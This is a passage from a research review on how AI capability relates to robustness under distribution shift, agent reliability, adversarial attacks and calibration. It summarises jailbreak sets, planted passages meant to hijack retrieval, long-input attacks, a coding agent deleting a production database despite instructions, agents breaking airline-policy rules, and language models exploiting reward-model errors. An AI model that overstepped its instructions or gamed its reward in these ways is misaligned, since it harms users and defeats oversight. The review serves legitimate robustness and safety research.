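The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a gain from 98% to 99% is harder to achieve than one from 50% to 51%. Miller and colleagues stretch the ends of both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the line then has the form

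Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + offset.

With a slope of 0.7 and no offset, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 82% on shifted data, a 95% model gets about 88%, and a 99% model gets about 95%. All three lose accuracy, but the more accurate models lose less.

The team also ran experiments on CIFAR-10 that varied one thing at a time, such as the size of the model, how early training stopped, or the share of training images used (from 1% to 80%). Each change moved the models along the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under the new conditions. For these shifts, whatever raised the first also raised the second, in a fixed ratio. This is better evidence than a comparison of commercial products, because the training images all came from one source and no developer's policy affected the results.

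Miller and colleagues give a simplified mathematical explanation of why a line might appear. They model two classes of image as two clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier as a flat boundary between the clouds. The shift moves the centres of the clouds closer together by a factor α, widens each cloud by a factor γ, and pushes the centres some distance in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction in which any particular classifier separates the classes, so the push has little effect. Every classifier then loses the same proportion of its separation, and all of them fall on a line with a slope of α/γ. The argument requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. An attacker who has studied the classifier can choose the direction that reduces its accuracy most, and the line then disappears,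 so resistance to deliberate attack has to be tested separately.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

If better models do better on shifted data anyway, a gain on shifted data doesn't show that a training method made a model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed a correction for this. They fit the line to standard models, meaning those that received no special robustness training, and define a model's effective robustness as its height above the line:

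ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is accuracy on familiar data, acc₂ is accuracy on shifted data, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. They pair this with relative robustness, which is simply the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces in the model it is applied to.

Suppose a firm sells software that recognises vehicles and tries three ways to improve its performance in fog. The figures in this example are invented.

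| Version | Accuracy in clear weather | Accuracy in fog | Fog accuracy predicted by the line | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 76% | 76% | 0 | – |
| Method A | 80% | 68% | 62% | +6 | −8 |
| Method B | 94% | 82% | 82% | 0 | +6 |
| Method C | 90% | 81% | 76% | +5 | +5 |

Method A loses less accuracy in fog than a model of its quality normally would, but the firm has no reason to use it because it is less accurate in both fog and clear weather. Method B helps in fog only by making the software better at everything. Only Method C adds accuracy in fog without adding any in clear weather. It is the kind of method a state could consider sharing with a rival, although the rival's software would then recognise more vehicles in fog.

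Taori and colleagues looked for real counterparts of method C among 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had received some explicit robustness treatment, and found very few. Most treatments left models on the line for the natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs or household objects in unusual settings. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied image collections, which had a small effect. Among the more accurate models, one trained on 11,000 image classes was 2.1 percentage points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. A model trained on Google's collection of 300 million images was 1.1 points above, but another trained on the same collection was slightly below, so the quantity of data alone does not explain the gains.

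Adversarial training, which exposes a model to images altered to mislead it, is a real counterpart of Method A. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models on video, where a classifier may recognise an object in one frame and lose it in the next. On one of the two video collections, these models stood on average 6.7 points above the line, but the training lowered their accuracy on the difficult frames by 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added blur or noise, was at most weakly related to robustness on natural shifts, so progress on simulated fog is little evidence of progress on real fog.

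### Where the line breaks

The clearest failure in Miller and colleagues' own experiments is on Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to detect whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted images come from a hospital that was not in the training data and that prepares and photographs its samples differently. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. For these models, accuracy at the familiar hospitals therefore gives almost no indication of accuracy at a new one.

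Random pixel noise was the other marked exception, with an R² of only 0.44. When the team replaced it with noise that had the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with the simplified account, in which a line appears only if the shift leaves the overall shape of the data intact. But real images differ greatly from the data in that account, and the team could not predict which natural shifts would produce a line.

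Pretraining, or training on other data first, had different effects on different tasks. Satellite-image models pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate on both old and new images, but they stayed on the same line as models trained only on satellite images, so their gains on new images were no larger than their gains on old images would predict. On wildlife cameras, pretrained models followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that pretraining on ImageNet helps a model recognise things from many angles, which is useful when cameras are in new places but not when every picture is taken from overhead.

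Later work found shifts where the relation is reversed. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report several datasets on which the models that did best on shifted data did worse on familiar data. They warn that researchers commonly select models by their accuracy on familiar data, which discards the models that would reveal an inverse relation. The same selection could have affected some of the evidence for straight-line relations elsewhere.

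Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced an inverse relation in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, again with satellite images. They used a version of the data in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the correct label, and gave training images wrong labels with a probability of one half. They trained more than 400 models in various configurations. Among models that had memorised the whole training set, including the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. The two accuracies rose together among models that had memorised a correctly labelled training set. They also rose together, though less closely, when the team stopped training before the models had memorised the errors.

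A model cannot memorise a wrong label from the relevant parts of an image, because those point to the right answer. It has to rely on irrelevant features, and those are what a change of conditions alters. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear classifier. Under their conditions, the chance that a shift makes the classifier get a previously correct example wrong is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

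Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²).

Here n is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest weights it gives them, γ is how far the shift pushes them in the harmful direction on average, σ is how much that push varies, and C is the classifier's largest margin of safety. If all the weights are 1, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and C is 10, the chance of error is at least about 12% with 25 irrelevant features, about 89% with 50, and more than 99.9% with 100.

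More data does not necessarily help. In the team's simulations, larger training sets always raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data when some labels were wrong, because a larger set contains more errors to memorise. A 50% error rate is extreme, the team added the errors itself, and other researchers had deliberately built the misleading clue into the dataset, so the result shows what can go wrong but is weak evidence of how often it does. Still, developers who label images automatically and train a model until it fits every one run a risk that their ordinary test scores will not reveal.

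An organisation with several models can get some idea of whether accuracy under familiar conditions is a safe guide to accuracy under new ones by measuring how often the models agree, which doesn't require labelled images from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of models give the same answer, right or wrong, across eight datasets. It reports that where accuracy under new conditions closely follows a line against familiar accuracy, agreement follows a line with almost the same slope and offset, and that where accuracy is only loosely related across conditions, so is agreement.

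### Measuring the reliability of agents

Conditions change for an AI agent when a user words a request unusually or a database starts returning dates in another format. The agent may also handle the same request differently when it is repeated. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) set out to measure such properties separately from accuracy. They divided reliability into four dimensions, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

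| Dimension | What it measures | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when the task is repeated | Whether it succeeds each time, which actions it takes and in what order, and how much time and money it uses |
| Robustness | Whether it keeps working when conditions change | Accuracy after tool failures, changes of data format and rewording, as a share of normal accuracy |
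| Predictability | Whether its confidence is a guide to its success | Calibration, and discrimination between its successes and failures |
| Safety | Whether it follows its rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them | The share of tasks without a violation, and the severity of violations |

Safety here covers damage done during legitimate work, such as refunding the wrong amount, but not deliberate misuse or attacks.

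The conference version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers ran them on two test suites. GAIA has 165 questions that people find fairly easy but that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

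Each agent attempted every task five times. The team turned off the setting that makes a model's output random, except in reasoning models, whose developers don't allow it. Some variation still remains because of rounding and the way servers group requests. For the robustness tests, the team had another model rewrite each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations, and made about a fifth of tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model checked the records for broken rules.

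The study's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Over the 24 months, it improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation among several, that τ-bench's fixed set of actions makes steady behaviour easier, whereas GAIA's use of the open web gives systems more ways to fail.

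### How the consistency score works

Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the overall score is the average across all tasks. A task that an agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0.

Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time and still differ greatly in practice. Suppose the first has a 0.9 chance of success on every task. Its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and its chance of solving a given task five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The second always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. Its consistency is 1 on every task, including the ones it fails, and it solves 90% of tasks five times in a row. Its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else, whereas the first agent could fail at any task.

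| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Tasks solved five times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 chance on every task | 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| Always solves the same 90% | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 chance on every task | 50% | 0 | 3% |
| Never solves anything | 0% | 1 | 0% |

These figures use the agents' true success rates. A test with only five runs per task gives somewhat higher scores on average, because an agent will by luck succeed or fail every time on some tasks. The first agent would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64, and the agent with even odds would score 0.2 instead of 0.

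The last row shows that the score is not fully independent of accuracy, since an agent too weak to solve anything is perfectly consistent. For example, a small model that always fails 80% of its tasks and solves the other 20% half the time would have an accuracy of 10% and a consistency of 0.8. A larger model that always solves 40% of the tasks, always fails 20%, and solves the remaining 40% half the time would have a higher accuracy, 60%, but a lower consistency, 0.6.

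### What improved and what did not

Consistency stayed low in all the models, including the newest. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. On GAIA, the amount of computing they used also varied widely. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

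That may be right, but there are two other possible explanations. Small models may score well on consistency because they fail consistently. The researchers think this happens on GAIA's harder questions, where some models became more consistent as they became less accurate. The reasoning models, which include most of the strongest in the study, also ran with their usual randomness, while the others ran with it turned off. The result is good evidence that greater capability has not made agents more consistent, but weaker evidence that it makes them less consistent.

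*Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each model three times. Most were highly accurate whenever they completed the task, but several that did very well on one run failed completely on another. Most benchmarks run each model only once, so they could have ranked those models among the best.

Robustness results were mixed. Nearly all the models handled broken tools and altered data formats, so those tests no longer distinguish between them, although the researchers acknowledge that they tried only a limited range of changes. Rewording a request still caused problems, to a degree that varied widely between models, and the newest models were generally only modestly better at handling it. On τ-bench, most of the strongest models handled rewording well, but on GAIA several lost a good deal of accuracy. The researchers think a slight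 misreading does little harm when only a few actions are possible, whereas on the open web it can send an agent on the wrong search and spoil everything that follows. If so, tests in a closed environment will make agents look more robust than they are.

Calibration improved noticeably from a poor starting point, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. On τ-bench, all the agents were still badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had begun to correct this. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than their predecessors. An agent may therefore correctly estimate that it fails about three times in ten, while its confidence in individual answers doesn't help a user decide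 which ones to check.

Part of the agents' apparent overconfidence came from errors in the benchmark. Calibration was markedly better on the 26 airline tasks without errors than on the full set of 50, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not generally improve on the 26 tasks, which suggests that benchmark errors do not explain the problems in those areas.

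Rule-following also got better. The τ-bench tests covered four kinds of violation: changing bookings without permission, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, and letting customers talk the agent out of company policy. The most capable models from each company broke these rules least often. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

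The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, which runs from 0.25 for minor violations to 1 for the worst. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 10% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.975, while one that does the most serious damage in 1% of its tasks scores higher, at 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Because an average can hide rare but serious damage in this way, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a separate warning.

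The test is also too small to rule out rare disasters. Each agent attempted 26 tasks five times, for 130 attempts in total. Even if the attempts were independent, an agent that broke no rules in any of them could still have a true violation rate of about 2%. By comparison, aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. GPT-4o, the language model that judged the records, is also older than many of the agents and could have missed some of their mistakes.

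Rabanser and colleagues believe that tests like theirs could have given warning of several real failures. In one, an AI coding assistant from Replit deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to. The researchers argue that testing the severity of its errors, or rewording the instruction, would have exposed the weakness. They made this judgement after the failures and did not run the tests on the products involved.

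### Question answering before and after 2024

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared several families of models as developers made them larger and trained them further to follow instructions. Questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too, but there was no level of difficulty at which users could trust the larger, further-trained models without checking their answers. These models also declined to answer less often than earlier ones and gave more answers that were plausible but wrong. Rewording a question affected the results less as models grew larger and were trained further, though not at every level of difficulty.

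The paper's title overstates its findings, since the same models also answered more questions correctly. However, users became less able to predict where the errors would fall. Those models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have directly replicated the study on newer ones. The closest is the agent study, which found that discrimination has stagnated on open-ended tasks. This suggests a similar problem in models from 2025 and 2026, although the two studies used different tests and their numbers cannot be compared.

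Newer evidence on wording supports Zhou and colleagues' claim that scale helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) adds subtly varied versions of each prompt to IFEval, a test of whether models obey precise instructions. Its measure, reliable@10, depends on how a model handles ten such versions. Even GPT-5, the most reliable model tested, scored 18.3% lower in relative terms on this measure than on the original test. The largest drop was 61.8%, for one of the smallest Qwen models.

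Some of that drop would occur even if wording made no difference, because a model with a 98% chance of obeying any one version of an instruction would obey ten in a row only 82% of the time. Comparing models is more informative. Newer and larger models generally did better, so reliability under rewording tends to rise with capability. But Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.0 and its predecessor of the same size, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 57.1, so the gain must come from a change in training. And the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 beat the 32-billion version on the varied prompts, even though it was less accurate on the original ones. These differences suggest that developers can improve this kind of reliability without making models larger.

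Consistent answers can also mislead users. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which 38 models took a graduate economics examination of 60 tasks, with and without a distracting detail added to each question. The detail cut the share of answers whose reasoning matched the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%. The models did not become less coherent or less consistent overall, although how repeatable their wrong answers were depended on the type of model, for instance on whether it reasons by default. Running a question twice can reveal errors that vary between runs, but a user could easily get the same wrong answer both times if the question itself induces the mistake.

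### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, against the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would always be consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence every time, but they consider this practically irrelevant because current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They expect that gap to persist, since researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until it closes, two models with equal accuracy can still differ in a way that matters to whoever deploys them, because one may fail on the same tasks every time while the other fails on different tasks each time.

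The last point is the weakest part of the reply. Harder benchmarks keep scores below 100%, but they don't make a fixed job, such as handling an airline's refunds, any harder. On such a job, accuracy could get so close to perfect that a reliability score would have little left to measure. How close it has to get depends on the job. An agent with a 99% chance of success on each task would get through 100 tasks without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it would do so 90% of the time. If a person reviews every result before it takes effect, 99% may be acceptable, and in brainstorming some variation between runs is even welcome. The gap between 99% and 99.9% matters much more for a system that acts alone.

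The objection mostly holds for image classifiers whose accuracy under a given shift closely tracks their standard accuracy, because a separate score for robustness to that shift adds little. For agents, it has some force for calibration and rule-following, which have improved along with capability. It has much less force for repeat-run consistency and for discrimination on open-ended tasks, which have improved little in two years of rapid progress.

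Rabanser and colleagues also defend measuring reliability because they are confident it will speed up the development of more capable models, since developers have to understand where and why agents fail before they can build better ones. If they are right, a rival given only the tests, and no training method, could still use the results to decide what to fix.

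## Are more capable systems harder to attack?

More capable systems do better on difficult examples collected in advance. Extra size or accuracy is a much less dependable protection against an attacker who adapts to the particular system. Developers can harden a system by training it on attacks, but this takes a lot of extra compute and, in image classifiers, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

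### Average cases and worst cases

Ordinary accuracy is an average over typical inputs, so an error on one picture in a million hardly affects it, but an attacker looks for that picture. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that some programs play the board game Go better than any human yet still lose to simple attacks.

The difference also shows in what training tries to achieve. Let L measure how wrong a model f is about an input x whose correct label is y. Ordinary training lowers the average of L(f(x), y) over the training data. Training for adversarial robustness lowers the average of

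max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y),

where δ is a change to the input and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. A common rule for small photographs lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 8. That is about 3% of the scale, and people usually overlook it.

Very small changes to an image can matter because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 colour values. Suppose a very simple classifier gives them all equal weight. If every value moves by the same small amount in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and their combined effect is typically about 55 times that of a single change (the square root of 3,072). If every change pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer, the combined effect is 3,072 times as large as a single change. A classifier can therefore cope with random noise and still fail when an adversary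 makes changes of the same size.

There are intuitive arguments on both sides. Ren and colleagues report the view that a truly superintelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks. They also report the reply that optical illusions fool highly evolved brains and that attackers improve along with defenders.

### Fixed tests and fitted attacks

ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard. Across 63 standard image models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on it had a correlation of 0.979 with accuracy on ImageNet. They think such collections may have measured something separate in earlier models but now hardly differ from a test of general performance. Every model is tested on the same photographs, so ImageNet-A works like a harder exam, on which better models score higher.

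Altering a test's examples doesn't necessarily weaken its correlation with general capability. AdvGLUE scores had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, compared with about 0.62 for the same kinds of language question without AdvGLUE's typos and paraphrases.

Larger image models also withstand generic alterations better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports failure rates averaged over random disturbances, geometric masks and several standard sets of difficult images. They fell from nearly 50% for a compact model to under 15% for a very large one. The fitted line is

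failure rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters),

so a model with ten times as many parameters fails about 13 percentage points less often. But none of these alterations seems to be fitted to the individual model, so the result belongs with ImageNet-A, despite the word "adversarial" in the title.

The results differ when the test computes a new alteration for each model. Across 63 adversarially trained models tested this way on ImageNet, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.418 between accuracy and resistance to attack. Taken alone, this suggests that more accurate image models are easier to attack.

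The choice of models explains much of the negative correlation. Of the 64 entries on the published list, 52 are versions of four related designs, and nearly all of those 52 differ only in the strength of the attacks used in their training, from barely perceptible to severe. Training on stronger attacks tends to raise resistance and lower ordinary accuracy, so a set made up mostly of such versions is likely to show this pattern. The correlation therefore reflects the effect of one training setting more than the effect of capability.

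In another set of models, the hardest to attack were also more accurate than average. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 hardened image models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same standard suite of attacks. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models averaged 77.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures, against 73.1% for all 30. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust averaged 93.7%, against 87.5% for all 98. These models differ in design, training data and method but face attacks of the same size. Whether more accurate models are harder or easier to attack thus depends on why the models in the sample differ.

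Ren and colleagues compare one of their three jailbreak sets to the fitted image attacks. But all three sets contain prompts prepared in advance and reused on every model, so they are fixed tests too, and fitting cannot explain their low correlations with capability. One likely reason is that they measure whether a model refuses, which depends on its developer's safety training, whereas ImageNet-A measures whether a model can find the right answer.

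RuLES tests whether models obey simple rules under varying pressure, while keeping the task much the same. The correlation between scores and capability was 0.42 in the basic version, 0.24 when users made unrelated requests, and 0.16 when users tried to talk the model into breaking the rule. With 26 models, these differences could be due to chance, although they are in the expected direction.

### Adversarial training and the price in accuracy

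Adversarial training repeatedly alters training examples to mislead the current version of a model, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. On CIFAR-10, each step of the usual form takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

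It also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered examples. According to Bunzel's summary, Tsipras and colleagues argued theoretically in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that this trade-off is inherent and not merely a result of poor training. An invented example shows how such a trade-off can arise.

Suppose software sorts photographs of vehicles into tanks and lorries. The vehicle's outline indicates the right answer in 95% of pictures, and an attacker cannot change it without being noticed. Thousands of faint clues in the texture, taken together, always indicate the right answer, but an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes. The software has no way to detect an attack, so it must use the same rule for normal and attacked pictures. Following the texture would make it right on every normal picture but wrong on every attacked one, while following the outline would make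 it right on 95% of both.

| How often the software sides with the texture | Accuracy in normal use | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 95% |
| One time in five | 96% | 76% |
| Half the time | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Always | 100% | 0% |

Every percentage point of normal accuracy above 95% lowers accuracy under attack by 19 points. No amount of further training on the same clues changes this ratio. It would change if the software found another clue that the attacker could not alter, such as the shape of the wheels, because that could raise accuracy both with and without an attack. The trade-off is therefore permanent unless such clues exist and the software can find them with more data or a larger model.

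Bunzel measured the accuracy lost through hardening by comparing each hardened model with ordinary ones. The last column of the table uses only the 90 hardened models that could be compared with the published accuracy of an ordinary model of exactly the same design.

| Pictures | Limit on the attack | Hardened models | Mean accuracy, ordinary pictures | Mean accuracy, attacked pictures | Mean difference from the same design without hardening |
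|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | A weaker limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 steps per colour value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4 steps per colour value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

Only one of those 90 models was more accurate on ordinary pictures than its unhardened counterpart, by 0.4 points. The average loss of accuracy may be understated on ImageNet, because some of the comparison figures come from an older training recipe that has since been improved. But the comparison figures come from many sources, and nobody trained the pairs side by side. The CIFAR-100 figure is based on only ten models.

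### What more data and compute buy for image models

The accuracy gap between hardened and ordinary models has narrowed since 2019. That year, the average hardened ImageNet model on the leaderboard was 25 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best ordinary model at the time. In 2024, the gap was about 14 points. On CIFAR-10, it fell from about 12 points in 2019 to 6 in 2023, then rose to 8 in 2024. These averages depend on which models researchers submitted each year, and they don't separate the effect of more data and compute from that of better designs and training methods. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024.

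Bartoldson and colleagues isolated the effect of scale on resistance itself. They adversarially trained eight sizes of one design, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures. The pictures came from seven versions of image-generating software whose output varied in realism. They then fitted the results with a formula of the kind that researchers use to predict how language models improve with size:

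loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss here combines errors on ordinary and attacked pictures. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E. More realistic pictures reduce B and E.

The fit showed that earlier teams had split their compute badly between larger models and more training pictures. With a better split, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record using 20% less training compute. Then, using more compute and 300 million artificial pictures, they raised accuracy under attack from 71% to 74%. The formula predicts that this accuracy will level off near 90% however much data or compute a developer adds. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the team estimates would take 25,000 of the leading chips of the time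 about 3,000 years. Their best model needed a little over 10²¹, roughly a billionth as many.

They also asked people to classify attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. By their estimate, human accuracy on the whole attacked set would also be about 90%, because the attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. A machine as good as a person would therefore still appear to fail about one time in ten. The human study was small, and the prediction extrapolates far beyond the models they trained. But the gap between 74% and 90% is large, and scale alone was closing it very slowly.

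### Language models of different sizes

Howe and colleagues came close to a clean test of the scaling claim by using Pythia, a public family of language models of many sizes, all trained on the same text. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

The researchers trained the models to sort text in six ways, such as telling spam from genuine email or positive film reviews from negative ones. They then added hostile text to each input using three attack methods of different strength. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly on the original input. Otherwise a weak model's ordinary mistakes would have counted as successful attacks, a problem that affects several of the safety benchmarks discussed earlier.

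Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to attack on two of the four tasks tested. Most of the models already did well on the easier tasks before any attack, so differences in ability explain little of this variation.

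In one further test, larger models did resist attacks better at every step up in size. The team attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5 to get them to answer harmful questions. The researchers believe size helped because the chat versions had received safety training, and larger models learn more from the same amount of it. They did not test this explanation by training chat models with and without safety training.

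Their experiments with adversarial training do support the idea that larger models learn faster from it. In each round, a model trained on 1,000 examples, some of them attacked. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall. For example, a hypothetical model ten times the size that needed half as many rounds would still use about five times as much compute.

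Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or rose during this training, unlike in the image models. These are fairly narrow classification tasks, and some leave little room for improvement, so the result does not show that a general chat model could be hardened without losing accuracy.

Larger models also resisted attacks better when the attack changed slightly. The team had trained the models on hostile text at the end of the input. When the hostile text came a little before the end, the large models kept most of their resistance, but the small ones lost much of theirs. When it came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. Training a model to resist a known attack can therefore give developers a false sense of security about attacks they have not anticipated.

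### When both sides spend more

An attacker with more compute can search longer for an input that works. Howe and colleagues found that attacks succeeded steadily more often as the attacker spent more, against both ordinary and hardened models. They therefore measured how much an attacker must spend to keep a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the relation is roughly

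attack compute needed = c × (defence compute)^b.

In their experiments, b was always below 1. If b were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled the compute used for training would force the attacker to use only 41% more. An attacker who also doubled their compute would therefore succeed more often. The defender did even worse against a kind of attack not used in training.

However, the balance shifted towards the defender as models grew. In the spam task, for the same amount of defence compute, larger models took more compute to attack. This is partly because the attacker has to run the model many times, and a larger model takes more compute to run. If the trend continued, a sufficiently large model would take more compute to attack than to defend.

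That conclusion is extrapolated from models that are small by current standards. The work was mostly on classifiers, because an attack on a classifier clearly succeeds or fails, whereas another model has to judge whether a chat model's answer is harmful. The team tested only one kind of defence, and its method of finding attacked examples for that defence used a lot of compute. Methods that use less compute might favour the defender, and so might combining several defences, as large developers probably do. The researchers also note that a more capable model is a more attractive target, so its attackers may be willing to spend more.

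### Reasoning at run time and hostile text

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba and colleagues, 2025), cited by Howe and colleagues, suggests that giving a model more compute while it answers can reliably improve its resistance to attack. If this holds, run-time compute would link robustness to capability more closely than model size does, because longer reasoning is also one of the main ways recent models have become more capable.

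But another recent gain in capability, the ability to read far more text at once, has made some attacks easier. Attacks that exploit very long inputs succeed more often as the input grows, and Howe and colleagues report that they are often more successful against larger models that can read more text. Nobody had established whether the length of the attack causes this or models built for long inputs are more vulnerable in general.

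Hostile text matters most when a system acts on what it reads, as an AI agent does when it searches the web. The earlier audit by Wang and colleagues showed that agents' resistance to such text is hard to compare, because more capable models produced more valid outputs and so had more of their cases counted. One way to avoid that problem is to test the components that decide what a system reads. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies two such components, one that finds passages relevant to a query and one that ranks them. An attacker may plant a passage in the collection to make the system retrieve advertising, misinformation or malicious content. The test is unambiguous because the attack succeeds when an irrelevant passage outranks a relevant one.

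The study also covers reward models, which score a language model's answers during preference-based fine-tuning. The language model can act as an attacker even though no one designed it to, because it learns to give whatever answers score highly, including ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Tamber and colleagues report that training a model against one kind of attack often fails to protect it from others. Training against several kinds together gave stronger resistance, sometimes even to the attack that a single method targeted, and improved the models' performance on their ordinary task. Language models trained with reward models hardened this way exploited scoring errors less and behaved more as intended.

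This is the opposite of the usual result for image classifiers. It is also an example of capability spillover, because a government that shared the method would also be sharing a way to build better search systems. The difference from image classifiers may come from the task. A search component that an irrelevant sentence can mislead also performs poorly in normal use, whereas ordinary photographs don't contain the precise changes that an attacker computes. Tamber and colleagues note that earlier hardening methods often did make models that write free text less useful. They also found that weak attacks made models look more robust than they were, and that differences between models appeared only when the simulated attacker had a large budget.

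## Do more capable models know better when they are wrong?

More accurate models are usually better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though the evidence is stronger for image classifiers than for language models. How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends more on its design, its training and the difficulty of the questions than on its overall accuracy. On open problems in mathematics, a leading 2026 model's confidence implied about six times as many successes as it achieved.

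### Calibration error and the Brier score

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and n is the total. Ren and colleagues used a close relative, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. It squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

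The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If a model's confidence is p and its chance of being right is q, its average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

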